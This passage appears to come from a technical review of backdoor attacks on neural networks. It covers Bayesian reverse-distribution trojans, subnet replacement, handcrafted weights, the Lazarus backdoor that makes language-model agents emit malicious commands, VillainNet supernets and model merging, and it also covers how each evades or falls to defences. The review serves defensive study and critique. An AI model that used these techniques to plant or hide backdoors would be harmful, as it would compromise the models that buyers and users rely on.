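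Pan and Mishra then "use the negative of computed GMM as the reverse distribution", where GMM stands for Gaussian mixture model. Taken literally, this can't work, because probabilities can't be negative. They may mean the mirror image, in which an output of 3 becomes −3. That is a valid distribution, but it doesn't cancel the original unless the two draws are linked. Suppose the benign score has mean 3 and variance 1, and the trojan independently produces a score with mean −3 and variance 1. Their sum has mean 0 but variance 2, twice that of the benign score.

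The attack could still succeed, because the attacker also adds a fixed value for the target class, and a large enough value would outweigh everything else. But then the reverse distribution isn't needed, because the merging layer that *BadNets* considered and rejected could produce the same effect with a constant alone.

The trojan subnetwork has five layers, modelled on LeNet-5, an early digit classifier. It trains without class labels. Its goal is to produce the reverse distribution, and the error measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the desired distribution $P$ and the one produced, $Q$:

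$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and large when $Q$ gives little probability to values that are common under $P$. Swapping the distributions generally changes the result. If $P$ is a fair coin and $Q$ is a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, $\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q)$ is 0.51 and $\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P)$ is 0.37.

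As evidence of cancellation, Pan and Mishra report divergences of 0.04 to 0.33 between the fitted mixture and the benign distribution. These divergences measure how well the mixture describes the benign output, but not what happens when the two networks' outputs are added.

### Two different averages

The sum of $n$ ordinary numbers is $n$ times their average. Pan and Mishra base their merger on this fact and propose to find an average of the distributions and multiply it by $n$.

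Their first slip is defining an average as the number with the smallest total distance to all the others, which is the median. The mean minimises the total *squared* distance. For 0, 0 and 9, the median is 0, and three times 0 isn't the sum.

For distributions, they replace distance with the divergence. The text chooses $\mathrm{KL}(P_i \,\|\, P_\theta)$, where $P_i$ is one of the original distributions and $P_\theta$ is the average. But the formula they differentiate is $\mathrm{KL}(P_\theta \,\|\, P_i)$. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (2022) gives the solution for each direction, and they are different:

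$$P_\theta(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i P_i(x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad P_\theta(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\prod_i P_i(x)^{1/n}$$

The left one, for the direction in the text, averages the probabilities and keeps the peaks of widely separated originals. The right one, for the direction in the formula, multiplies them, and $Z$ makes the total equal 1. If any original gives a value zero probability, so does the product. The directions are easy to confuse because their names aren't standard. *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (2026) calls the first one forward, while *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls it reverse.

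Correcting the direction wouldn't fix the method, because multiplying either average by $n$ gives the wrong answer. When $n = 2$, multiplying the probabilities themselves makes them add up to 2 rather than 1, so the sensible reading is to draw a value from the average distribution and double it. For example, two independent Gaussian weights could have means 0 and 4, each with variance 1.

| Method | Mean | Variance |
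|---|---|---|
| Correct sum of the two weights | 4 | 2 |
| Doubling a draw from the average in the text | 4 | 20 |
| Doubling a draw from the average in the formula | 4 | 4 |

The errors of two independent draws often partly cancel, but doubling a single draw doubles its error. The average in the text gives an even larger variance because it has two separate peaks, which make its variance 5 before doubling. With the average in the formula, merging $n$ weights of equal variance gives a variance $n$ times too large.

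The mean is correct here only because the variances are equal. If the second weight had variance 4, the average in the formula would lie closer to the first weight, and doubling it would give a mean of 1.6 instead of 4.

The correct sum is much easier to calculate. For independent Gaussians, the means add and so do the variances:

$$\mathcal{N}(\mu_1, \sigma_1^2) + \mathcal{N}(\mu_2, \sigma_2^2) \;\rightarrow\; \mathcal{N}(\mu_1 + \mu_2,\; \sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2)$$

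For the Gaussian weights that Pan and Mishra use, this is the analytical solution for replacing two distributions with one, although they write that there is none. It also removes their main reason for thinking that Bayesian networks prevent model injection.

### What remains of the merging claim

Even correct addition wouldn't merge the two networks. It combines two weights that carry the same input to the same neuron, but a non-linear function still comes between the layers, as it does with fixed weights. Pan and Mishra also don't explain how to pair the weights of the five-layer trojan with those of the eight-layer benign network. The method as printed therefore doesn't support their claim that merging is guaranteed to preserve the original architecture.

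A supplier could avoid this problem by using the block arrangement from the earlier toy example instead of adding distributions. Each run of a Bayesian network is a run of an ordinary network with freshly drawn weights, so the arrangement can still hide a trojan within a fixed architecture. An inspector could also find the trojan's block in the same way as in that example.

### Results on Iris, MNIST and CIFAR-100

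Pan and Mishra tested their attack on Iris (four measurements each of 150 flowers from three species), MNIST's handwritten digits, and CIFAR-100's small photographs in 100 classes. They report 100% success on all three. On Iris, a model-injection attack that they call BadNet reached at most about 60%, and data poisoning reached 42%. Neither exceeded 25% on CIFAR-100, though both reached 100% against ordinary networks on every dataset. The new attack took about 13 minutes to train, compared with 47 for BadNet and 18 for poisoning.

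The paper does not report the merged network's clean accuracy. Its only accuracy figure is a baseline of 99.5%, which it defines as the accuracy of the benign network. The merged network's clean accuracy is needed because a network that always answered with the attacker's class would also have a 100% success rate. It matters especially here because a merger that inflated the variances would probably make the network less reliable on ordinary inputs.

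The comparison attacks are hard to interpret too. Unlike the original *BadNets*, the BadNet attack here relies on model injection. Pan and Mishra had called this infeasible in a Bayesian network, and they don't explain how they did it. The attack's low scores may reflect a poor merger. The poisoning result differs sharply from the 88% to 90% that Subedar and colleagues measured, although CIFAR-10 has far fewer classes than CIFAR-100 and the training differed. On Iris, random guessing would pick the attacker's species a third of the time, so 42% is little better than chance.

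The size of the trigger is also unclear. Attack success passed 90% at a "ratio of noise" below 0.25, but the paper doesn't define this ratio beyond explaining that higher values mean more changes to the input.

The reported success could be real even though the mathematics is wrong. The code may use a different merger from the one in the paper, or the fixed value added for the target class may account for most of the success. Testing the attack without the reverse distribution, or with correctly added Gaussians, would help to settle this, but Pan and Mishra report neither test. They also don't report running pruning or a scanner on the merged network. A buyer with access to the weights could replace each weight's distribution with its mean and scan the resulting ordinary network. A backdoor that works on nearly every draw of the weights would probably still be present in that network.

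*Backdoor Attacks on Bayesian Neural Networks using Reverse Distribution* has one version on public record, dated 18 May 2022, and no recorded journal publication. There seems to be no replication, published reply or public code for the attack.

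## Subnet replacement and handcrafted weights: reusing neurons already in the network

The toy example of a merged trojan needed a spare neuron, which the supplier set aside before training the benign network. Two attacks from 2021 don't need this preparation because they turn existing neurons in a finished network into a trigger detector. They change only the weights, so the architecture stays as the buyer ordered it. Subnet replacement overwrites a narrow chain of neurons with a detector that the attacker trained separately. Handcrafting changes the weights of selected neurons directly, without training on poisoned data.

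### A chain one channel wide

*Subnet Replacement* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) proposed that an attacker could put a backdoor into any network of a known architecture, whatever its weights. *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2021) described the attack more fully and tested it on several widely used image classifiers.

The attacker first trains a very thin network. It is as deep as the target but usually has only one neuron per layer, or one channel in a convolutional layer (a channel is the set of values that one filter produces across the image). Its single output $c(x)$ should be 0 on a clean image and a large number $a$, such as 20, on a triggered one. Training therefore minimises the average of

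$$c(x)^2 + \lambda\,(c(x') - a)^2$$

where $x'$ is the image with the trigger added and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two aims.

The attacker then picks one channel in each layer of the target network and overwrites the connections between these channels with the thin network's weights. Every connection between the chain and its neighbours becomes zero. The chain's last neuron feeds only the score of the attacker's class $r$, which is now roughly

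$$s'_r(x) \approx s_r(x) + c(x)$$

The merging layer that *BadNets* rejected makes the same kind of addition, but here neurons that the buyer ordered do the work.

The procedure doesn't depend on the target's original weights. The attacker must know which output belongs to class $r$ and must know the architecture, because the chain needs the right number and type of layers. The training images don't need labels, since the correct value of $c(x)$ is 0 for every clean image. They don't have to come from the original training set, though they should resemble it. Qi and colleagues assume that the attacker has only a small number of such images, but their experiments used the whole CIFAR-10 training set and about 20,000 images from ImageNet, so the experiments don't show how few would be enough.

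### Spare capacity and lost accuracy

Clean accuracy can fall because the network loses the neurons that the chain replaces, and because the chain may respond to some clean images by mistake. The first effect is small in a wide network. One channel is over 6% of a layer with 16 channels, but only 0.2% of VGG-16's widest layers, which have 512. The whole chain takes up less than 0.05% of VGG-16's capacity.

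Qi and colleagues repeated each test ten times. On CIFAR-10 they attacked ten separately trained networks of each type, and on ImageNet they replaced ten randomly chosen chains in one public network of each type.

| Network and dataset | Median attack success | Median loss in clean accuracy | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.2 points | 0.7 points |
| Wide-ResNet-40, CIFAR-10 | 99.7% | 0.6 points | 1.0 points |
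| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 99.7% | 3.5 points | 65.5 points |
| MobileNet-V2, CIFAR-10 | 99.7% | 9.4 points | 19.3 points |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 99.9% | 1.3 points | 4.1 points |
| ResNet-101, ImageNet | 100% | 5.7 points | 18.4 points |
| MobileNet-V2, ImageNet | 99.9% | 13.6 points | 32.9 points |

The paper's introduction gives an accuracy loss of only 0.02 points for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, but that is the best of the ten runs. In three of the ten ResNet-110 runs, accuracy fell by more than 20 points, and in the worst it fell from 93.3% to 27.9%. An ordinary acceptance test would catch that, but a dishonest supplier could run the same test before delivery and choose a chain that lowers accuracy only slightly. These failures therefore mostly limit attackers who can't test the altered network.

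### Triggers in photographs

For the results in the table, software pasted a picture of a phoenix onto each image. A printed phoenix in a real scene is harder to recognise because its size, angle and lighting vary. Qi and colleagues trained a chain on simulations of these changes and made it two channels wide, because one channel has little capacity for the task.

They tested it with 28 photographs of the phoenix in seven scenes, including on a T-shirt, on a notebook and behind a beer glass. The attack succeeded on 21 of the 28, and the network classified all nine clean photographs correctly. This is better evidence than the single stop sign in *BadNets*, but the sample is still small. This backdoor also reduced accuracy more than the digital version did, lowering VGG-16's score on ImageNet from 73.4% to 67.2%.

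The chain's small size also limits its use with more abstract triggers. One test used a photo filter as the trigger, which changes the colours and sharpness of the whole image. Even a chain three channels wide couldn't reliably separate filtered images from clean ones. The attacker's options ranged from 92% attack success with 63.0% clean accuracy to 18% attack success with 70.2% clean accuracy.

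### Tampering after delivery

In the attacks described so far, the supplier usually adds the backdoor. Subnet replacement also lets an outsider add one to an honest supplier's network after the buyer has tested and accepted the network. The outsider needs a way to change the weights on the buyer's computer, such as malicious software that a user installs by mistake.

Earlier attacks that edited weights after delivery needed gradients from each victim's own network. Computing them means running the network on the victim's machine or copying it elsewhere, and either might attract attention. In subnet replacement, the attacker prepares the chain in advance, so the software only has to write fixed numbers in fixed places, and the same numbers fit every network of that architecture. Qi and colleagues call the attack universal regardless of a network's task, which seems too strong, because a chain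 that stays inactive on photographs of animals might not stay inactive on X-rays.

Such an attacker can't test chains before choosing one and risks an obvious collapse like the one in ResNet-110. With a wide network, the user would probably notice nothing.

The simplest protection is to record a hash of the accepted file and check it before each use. Qi and colleagues write that practitioners seldom consider even this, and that PyTorch, a popular framework, loaded an altered file without verifying it. They also showed, on both Windows and Linux, that malicious software can evade a file check by substituting the weights while a program is loading them. The file on disk never changes, so its hash or a supplier's signature would still be valid. To detect the substitution, the buyer would have to check the weights in memory, using tools that the attacker hasn't also altered.

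### Handcrafted weights, layer by layer

In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) point out that research on dishonest suppliers had focused on poisoned training, although a supplier can set any weight directly to any value.

A single neuron can act as a logical AND, as in the two-input example at the start, and different weights and biases turn it into an OR or a NOT. A programmer could combine these to build a detector for any trigger. This is easy in an empty network, but in a trained one the neurons are already in use, so the attacker looks for neurons that contribute little to its normal performance.

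In the convolutional layers, the attacker silences one filter at a time and measures accuracy on a small sample of images. In the networks that Hong and colleagues tested, about 90% of the filters could be changed individually while losing less than 5% accuracy. The attacker replaces part of a few such filters with a copy of the trigger's pattern, because a filter responds most strongly to a pattern that matches its own weights. Each later convolutional layer receives activations rather than pixels, so the attacker runs some images through the network with and without the trigger and uses the average difference in activations as the pattern for that layer.

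Next, the attacker finds neurons in the fully connected layers that already react slightly differently when the trigger is present, and strengthens the weights that carry this difference until triggered and clean activations barely overlap. The attacker then lowers these neurons' biases to keep their outputs at or near zero on clean inputs. This also protects their weights from fine-tuning on clean data, which can't change a neuron that outputs zero. Finally, the attacker increases the weights from these neurons to the score of the chosen class.

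For larger networks, Hong and colleagues also adjust the trigger. They search for a pattern that already strongly activates the network's early layers, then edit only the later layers. This combines an adversarial example with a backdoor, but the attacker gives up some control over how the trigger looks.

### Results on four datasets

The tests covered handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), small photographs (CIFAR-10), and faces. The ranges below cover up to four triggers: a square, a checkerboard, a random pattern, and a watermark.

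| Network | Dataset | Original accuracy | Accuracy after editing | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Digits | 97% | 94–95% | 100% |
| Fully connected | House numbers | 81% | 80–81% | 96–100% |
| Convolutional | House numbers | 89% | 86–88% | 99–100% |
| Convolutional | CIFAR-10 | 92% | 91% | 96–100% |
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | 92% | 92% | 100% |
| Inception-ResNet | Faces | 98% | 99% | 99% |

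Attack success was at least 96% in every test, and clean accuracy fell by no more than about three points. Poisoned networks did about as well, so the main advantage of handcrafting for the attacker is convenience. On CIFAR-10, handcrafting worked every time with 50 images, whereas poisoning needed at least 1,000 for comparable results. The edits took a few minutes on a laptop for the smaller networks and about an hour for the face recogniser. An attacker could therefore download a public model, edit it and republish it without its training data.

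### Defences against the two attacks

Neural Cleanse failed against subnet replacement. On a VGG-16 network with a poisoned backdoor, it recovered a small pattern that matched the real trigger. On the network with a replaced chain, it recovered large patterns that resembled a bird, the attacker's target class, and these worked about as well on the clean network. The search probably failed for much the same reason as with TrojanNet. Qi and colleagues found that the chain contributes very little to the slope the search follows. Hong and colleagues evaded Neural Cleanse by using larger triggers or accepting a less reliable backdoor.

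The results of fine-pruning depend on how much accuracy the defender will give up. Qi and colleagues pruned heavily and then fine-tuned for 20 epochs. This removed the poisoned backdoor completely, but the replaced chain still worked on 99% of triggered images. Both networks lost about 20 points of clean accuracy, which left them of little use. Hong and colleagues stopped at a loss of 5%. Handcrafted backdoors still worked on 81% to 96% of triggered images, and poisoned ones on 69% to 98%. On CIFAR-10, handcrafted backdoors were less durable than poisoned ones by 5 to 17 points.

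Both tests targeted inactive filters in convolutional layers. But the chain's channels in those layers may be active on clean images, and the handcrafting procedure avoids filters that are easy to prune. The neurons that must stay inactive on clean inputs are in the fully connected layers, just before the output. Neither paper reports pruning those layers. Deleting an inactive neuron there should not reduce accuracy on clean inputs, so pruning these layers is an obvious test for a defender.

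Five epochs of fine-tuning alone left handcrafted backdoors with 88% to 100% attack success. Hong and colleagues argue that fine-tuning must eventually work, since enough of it amounts to training from scratch. This may not be true, because the biases they set silence some neurons, and those neurons stay unchanged however long training continues unless changes in earlier layers reactivate them. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* reports that a *BadNets*-style backdoor fell below 2% attack success when researchers reset the weights and retrained the network on clean ImageNet data. A full reset should also destroy a handcrafted backdoor, since it too exists only in the weights, but the buyer then pays for the training that the purchase was meant to avoid.

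Handcrafted backdoors still worked at least 98% of the time after enough random noise was added to the weights to lower clean accuracy by 5%. Clipping the largest weights left them working at least 86% of the time. A method that reconstructs triggers from a network's reaction to altered images produced patterns that set off the backdoor up to 97% of the time in poisoned networks, but at most 23% of the time in handcrafted ones. The handcrafted networks also classified adversarial examples more accurately than the poisoned ones did, which could give false confidence to a buyer who tests for robustness.

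Screening inputs with STRIP worked better, at least for simple triggers. At a 10% false-alarm rate, STRIP caught 89% of images carrying the pasted phoenix in a network with a replaced chain and 82% in a poisoned network. Its detection rate was much lower for blended, physical and filter triggers.

In *BaDExpert* (2023), the defender fine-tunes a copy of the network on clean samples with deliberately wrong labels, which erases the copy's normal function but leaves the backdoor. The defender then uses the copy to help identify triggered inputs. In principle this suits subnet replacement, since the chain shares almost nothing with the benign network.

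### What remains visible in the weights

Subnet replacement leaves an obvious pattern of zeros. In a layer with 512 channels, the chain's channel takes input from only one of the 512 channels before it, and its other 511 connections are exactly zero. The same pattern repeats in the layers that follow. An inspector can look for it by following the nonzero connections, as in the toy example. The search has to start after the first layer, because the chain and the benign network take the same image as input, and it should treat very small weights as zeros. Some networks without a backdoor also contain many zeros left by pruning, but a single isolated path through the whole network, leading to one class, would be hard to explain.

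The chain's last connection may also stand out. In a MobileNet-V2 example, the chain's outputs on clean and triggered images differed by less than 0.1, so Qi and colleagues suggest a weight of 100 to amplify the difference and a bias of −130 to cancel the constant part. The paper doesn't test any inspection of the weights.

Handcrafted networks have no such isolated path, and their edited weights stay within each layer's normal range. Hong and colleagues plotted the distribution of weight values in a layer and found little difference between handcrafted, poisoned and clean networks. They conclude that a defender would struggle to find the edit by statistical analysis of the weights, even if the defender knows a clean version. This is true of the plots, but they ignore where each weight is, and two layers with the same values in a different order can compute different things. A neuron with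 several unusually large weights, or an unusual bias, could be invisible in a plot of the whole layer but easy to find by examining neurons one at a time.

### Comparing with a trusted copy

A defender who has the clean network itself, rather than a similar one, can subtract its weights from those of the suspect copy. The result is nonzero only along the chain and its severed connections after subnet replacement, or only at the edited weights after handcrafting. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger, and the attacker can't hide the edits by keeping them within a normal range. This is the most reliable check against either attack, but it requires a clean copy that the attacker couldn't have changed.

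A buyer who safely stored the accepted version can check for later tampering by comparing the model in use with that copy. Someone who downloads a modified copy of a public model can do the same with the original if it is still available. The comparison is harder if someone has legitimately fine-tuned the model or compressed its weights, because then nearly every weight differs. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) still recommends comparing such a model with its declared original, because ordinary fine-tuning and compression change weights broadly, whereas the paper's own backdoor changes a few neurons' weights by a lot. An attacker could also fine-tune a network after editing it, as Hong and colleagues suggest, so an inspector should rank the changes by size instead of only counting them.

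A buyer who commissions a new network has no trusted copy, because the supplier produced the only one. Hong and colleagues propose that suppliers prove they trained the network exactly as instructed, for example with a cryptographic proof, but there was no efficient way to do this when they wrote. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025) builds a defence on repeating the training instead. Two honest runs don't normally give identical weights, since even the hardware's arithmetic can vary slightly, so the buyer can't reveal tampering simply by subtracting a second run's weights from the supplier's.

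### Finding an edit without a reference

Without a trusted copy, an inspector has to recognise suspicious weights from the network alone. A practical advantage is that the inspector doesn't have to run the network or understand its inputs (*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, 2026). *Mitigating Backdoor Threats to Large Language Models* (2024) describes two common approaches. One tests whether any class's final-layer weights are outliers compared with those of the other classes. The other trains a classifier on the weights of many clean and backdoored networks.

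Backdoors often concentrate in a few neurons. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) examined ten earlier attacks and found that pruning the most prominent neurons erased the backdoor, while the network still performed well on clean inputs. But the researchers used the trigger to identify those neurons, as Gu and colleagues had done with their stickers. The paper also presents a new attack, Grond. A weight-based defence found the backdoor neurons of some of the other attacks but couldn't locate Grond's.

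Zeng and colleagues provide the most direct recent test, with an attack called Lazarus that applies handcrafting to language models. They report that Claude Code, an AI coding agent running Opus 4.5, discovered the attack's central idea on its own in February 2026. Lazarus targets models that act as agents, meaning other software carries out the commands they write. A short command can download and run a much longer program, so the backdoor only has to produce a few tokens (words or pieces of words).

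Lazarus uses dormant neurons, which can be silenced with little effect on the model's normal predictions, in the last layer of the type it edits. It assigns one neuron to each token of the command. If $h$ is the list of numbers entering the layer, neuron $n$ has the activation

$$a_n(h) = \text{silu}(g_n \cdot h)\,(u_n \cdot h), \qquad \text{silu}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

and adds $a_n(h)\,d_n$ to the layer's output. The function silu is a smooth relative of the ReLU. The weights $g_n$ and $u_n$ determine when the neuron is active, and $d_n$ determines which tokens it makes more likely. In the basic version of the attack, $g_n$ and $u_n$ are equal, so that the two factors always have the same sign and the neuron can never push against its own token. The weights in $d_n$ point towards that token, and they must be large enough to outweigh everything else the model has computed.

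Editing seven of the layer's more than 12,000 neurons, with 23 examples to fit the edit, made the 8-billion-parameter model Nemotron-Terminal predict the whole command in 98.8% of triggered sessions. On the larger Qwen3.6, the success rate was 51% with 23 examples and 83.7% with 2,393. No clean session produced the command. These rates come from recorded sessions in which the researchers supplied the earlier tokens of the command, so they don't measure how often an agent acting freely would complete the attack. On a benchmark of 88 terminal tasks, two edited versions of Qwen3.6 each completed 37, four fewer than the original, which is too small a difference to suggest a backdoor.

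Given this construction, a defender can also look for three signs: $g_n$ and $u_n$ pointing in the same direction, a $d_n$ that closely matches one token, and an unusually large $d_n$. Zeng and colleagues built a simple classifier from these signs and two others, which compare the sizes of each neuron's weights with those of its neighbours. They also asked two AI models to inspect 114 edited and 103 clean models, one at a time, without a reference copy or any hint of where to look.

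| Inspector | Edited models flagged | Clean models flagged | No verdict on edited models | No verdict on clean models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier using five signs | 91.4% | 9.7% | none | none |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.8% | 1.0% | 27.2% | 99.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% | 1.9% | 2.6% | 4.9% |

Astra never cleared any model, clean or edited, so in practice only its positive answers were useful. Opus 5.5 cleared most clean models, but it also cleared 41% of the edited ones, so a buyer who relied on its approval would have accepted 47 backdoored models.

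On a test set of 35 edited and 31 clean models, the classifier missed three backdoors and raised three false alarms. All the edited models were variants of the same three originals, and the random split put variants made by the same method in both the training and test sets. The classifier may therefore have learned to recognise Lazarus rather than edited weights in general. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they tested it only on this family of edits. Several of the signs it uses to detect edits depend on the parts of a language model's neuron, and would need replacing before anyone could use it on the image classifiers that Qi and colleagues or Hong and colleagues attacked.

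## VillainNet and merged adapters: backdoors in networks the buyer assembles

In most of the cases so far, the buyer used the network as delivered or retrained it. Other buyers assemble the final network themselves, either by cutting a smaller network out of the delivered weights to suit a device or by adding together weights from several suppliers. One purchase can then yield many different networks, and a backdoor may work in only some of them.

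### One set of weights, many networks

A supernet is a large network from which a device can extract many smaller ones, called subnetworks, without further training. The subnetworks share one set of weights. A phone might use a small, fast subnetwork when its battery is low and a larger, more accurate one while charging.

The number of subnetworks is huge because the choices multiply. In Once-for-All, the standard supernet design, the network has five blocks, and each block can have two, three or four layers. Each layer comes in three widths and three filter sizes, which makes nine variants. The total is

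$$(9^2 + 9^3 + 9^4)^5 \approx 2 \times 10^{19}$$

Sahni, Varshini and colleagues (2021) also give a figure of $10^{19}$ in *CompOFA*. They report that training such a supernet takes 1,200 hours of processor time, so buyers have a good reason to download a trained one.

*VillainNet* (Oygenblik, Vemulapalli and colleagues, 2025) describes a backdoor that works only when the device selects a particular subnetwork. In the paper's example, a self-driving car slows down in a storm and switches to a larger subnetwork, because it needs more accuracy and has more time to process each image. An attacker who ties the backdoor to that subnetwork can make the car misread signs only in storms. A tester who tried the right trigger in sunshine would see nothing wrong. The attacker has to know the supernet's architecture and the car's rule for selecting a subnetwork.

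### Confining a backdoor to one subnetwork

Ordinary data poisoning can't confine a backdoor to one subnetwork, because the subnetworks share weights. When Oygenblik and colleagues fine-tuned a whole traffic-sign supernet on poisoned images, attack success was close to 100% in virtually every subnetwork they sampled. When they poisoned only the target subnetwork, attack success still stayed above 50% in all but the smallest subnetworks. A buyer could have found the backdoor by scanning any of the affected subnetworks.

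VillainNet therefore trains the other subnetworks to ignore the trigger. At each step, the attacker runs triggered images $x'$ through the target subnetwork $s$ and through a randomly chosen subnetwork $s'$, and adjusts the shared weights to reduce

$$p\,\mathcal{L}(f_s(x'), r) + \delta(s, s')\,\mathcal{L}(f_{s'}(x'), z)$$

Here $r$ is the attacker's label, $z$ is the correct label, and $p$ sets the balance between the two aims. The factor $\delta$, between 0 and 1, determines how strongly training pushes $s'$ towards the correct label.

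Subnetworks that share weights can still react differently to the same trigger. Suppose the smallest subnetwork contains a neuron that adds 4 to the score of the attacker's class when the trigger is present. Every larger subnetwork contains that neuron too, but also has extra neurons, one of which can be trained to subtract 4 on the same trigger. The backdoor then works only in the smallest subnetwork. If the target is the largest subnetwork, the neuron that detects the trigger can be one that no smaller subnetwork uses. A medium-sized target needs a detecting neuron that smaller subnetworks lack and a neuron that cancels its effect in all the larger ones. This may be why, in the tests below, the backdoor leaked most from the medium-sized target.

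Oygenblik and colleagues tried three ways of calculating $\delta$. The first two measure how far $s'$ is from the target, one by the amount of computation it needs and the other by the widths and depths of its blocks. With these, training suppresses the backdoor most strongly in distant subnetworks and allows some leakage to close ones, which suits an attacker who wants the backdoor to work across a range of similar conditions. The paper also calls the third measure a distance, but its formula gives the share of the target's weights that $s'$ also uses. If the code follows the formula, training suppresses the backdoor most strongly in the subnetworks that share the most weights with the target. That would help explain why this version confined the backdoor most tightly on average.

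### Attack success and leakage

The main tests covered two supernets and two sets of images, traffic signs and CIFAR-10, with six target subnetworks for each combination. Attack success on the target ranged from 75.0% to 99.9% and was at least 99% in 12 of the 24 cases. The targets correctly classified 94% to 96% of clean traffic signs and 80% to 86% of clean CIFAR-10 photographs.

The backdoor sometimes also worked in subnetworks other than its target. Oygenblik and colleagues checked for this in each supernet's smallest, medium and largest subnetworks. In one CIFAR-10 case, the backdoor worked on 99.4% of triggered images in the smallest subnetwork, which wasn't the target, and in another it worked on 72.3% in the largest. The paper's text discusses only the second case.

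The researchers also sampled 1,000 subnetworks from one traffic-sign supernet after each attack. The table compares ordinary poisoning with VillainNet using computation and shared weights for $\delta$.

| Target | $\delta$ based on | Attack success on target | Highest in the sample | "Detectable" subnetworks per 1,000 | Average draws to find one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole supernet | ordinary poisoning | not given | 99.9% | 1,000 | 1 |
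| Smallest | computation | 76.3% | 19.7% | 44 | 23 |
| Smallest | shared weights | 83.1% | 18.3% | 13 | 77 |
| Medium | computation | 91.5% | 46.1% | 67 | 15 |
| Medium | shared weights | 92.2% | 38.6% | 28 | 36 |
| Largest | computation | 80.6% | 8.5% | 66 | 15 |
| Largest | shared weights | 99.4% | 11.1% | 4 | 250 |

The conference's reviewers of code and data gave the paper their badge for reproducible results, according to Oygenblik, in *villainnet presented at ccs 25*.

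### How many subnetworks a tester must draw

If a share $r$ of the subnetworks reveals the backdoor, the chance that at least one of $n$ random draws does so is

$$1 - (1 - r)^n$$

On average, the tester needs $1/r$ draws. For a 95% chance, the number is

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - r)} \approx \frac{3}{r}$$

In the hardest case in the table, $r$ is 4 in 1,000, so finding the backdoor takes 250 draws on average. But a tester who stopped at 250 would have a 37% chance of missing it, and being 95% sure of finding it would take 748 draws. If only one subnetwork in $10^{19}$ had the backdoor, a million draws would have a one in ten trillion chance of finding it.

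The headline figure of 66 draws is the average over 12 versions of the attack, and two hard cases raise it. Half the versions needed fewer than 30. Scanning 66 draws seems quite feasible for a buyer who cares, although a news item from Georgia Tech, where most of the team works, reports that detection would take 66 times more computing power and that the researchers consider this infeasible. Even if each scan took as long as Neural Cleanse needed for the large face classifier, 66 scans would take one machine about two weeks, and scans of a traffic-sign classifier should be faster because it has far fewer labels.

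A bigger problem is that Oygenblik and colleagues got these figures by measuring attack success with the trigger, which a buyer doesn't have, rather than by running a scanner. They counted a subnetwork as detectable if its attack success was more than two standard deviations above the average in a clean supernet. That threshold is very low when the results vary little. In the hardest case it was about 4%, compared with an average of 3.3% for a clean supernet, and the highest attack success in the sample was 11.1%. Neural Cleanse would probably find nothing in a subnetwork where the trigger fails nine times out of ten. A tester with a real scanner might therefore need far more than 250 draws, and possibly have to draw the target subnetwork itself.

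### Testing the subnetworks that the device will use

Testing a random sample of subnetworks is a poor strategy because a device won't select subnetworks at random. Oygenblik and colleagues expect it to use those with the best accuracy for a given speed. They point out that a backdoor confined to one arbitrary subnetwork out of $10^{19}$ would almost never become active, so the attacker has to target subnetworks that the device is likely to select. A buyer who knows the selection rule can test those first.

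The buyer can also reduce the number of subnetworks to check. Sahni and colleagues argue that most of the $10^{19}$ subnetworks are unnecessary, since a deep block works best if it is also wide. When they tied each block's width to its depth and fixed the filter sizes, only $3^5 = 243$ subnetworks remained, with an equally good trade-off between accuracy and speed. A buyer who restricts the device to those 243 can scan every one before deployment. Once extracted, each is an ordinary network with fixed weights, so standard scanners work on it as they do on any other network, with the same weaknesses.

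The traffic-sign supernet in the table may have been of this smaller kind. Oygenblik and colleagues write that a supernet in their evaluation could have up to $10^{19}$ subnetworks. But they took the traffic-sign supernet from Sahni and colleagues' implementation, and five of the six targets follow the rule that ties width to depth. The sixth doesn't, so it's unclear how many subnetworks a tester would have faced.

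### Merging by the buyer

A buyer who merges models adds weights together instead of selecting them. The buyer openly combines several complete models into one that can do all their tasks, and the attacker supplies only one of those models. This is different from the node merging that hid the trojan in the Florida attack.

The models must have the same architecture and descend from the same pretrained model. Let $\theta_{pre}$ be the weights of that model and $\theta_i$ the weights after supplier $i$ has fine-tuned it for one task. The difference, $\Delta_i = \theta_i - \theta_{pre}$, is called a task vector. The merged weights are

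$$\theta_{merged} = \theta_{pre} + \sum_i \lambda_i \Delta_i$$

The buyer chooses the coefficients $\lambda_i$, which lie between 0 and 1. Simple averaging of $N$ models sets each to $1/N$, and a common method called task arithmetic sets each to 0.3. Merging needs no training data and almost no computation, so it's an attractive way to reuse other people's published models.

### Why averaging dilutes an ordinary backdoor

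Suppose the attacker's fine-tuning turns a previously inactive ReLU neuron into a trigger detector. In the pretrained model, the neuron's input $z$ is −1 with or without the trigger. Fine-tuning raises it by 3 when the trigger is present, so the neuron outputs 2 and the backdoor works. A merger with $\lambda = 0.3$ scales the weight change to 30% of its size, so the trigger raises $z$ by only 0.9, to −0.1. The ReLU then outputs 0, and the neuron no longer responds to the trigger at all.

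This simple example leaves out the other models' task vectors. In *BadMerging*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) found that task vectors for different tasks are almost at right angles (average cosine similarity 0.042), so they barely reinforce or cancel one another. Most of the dilution therefore comes from the attacker's own coefficient.

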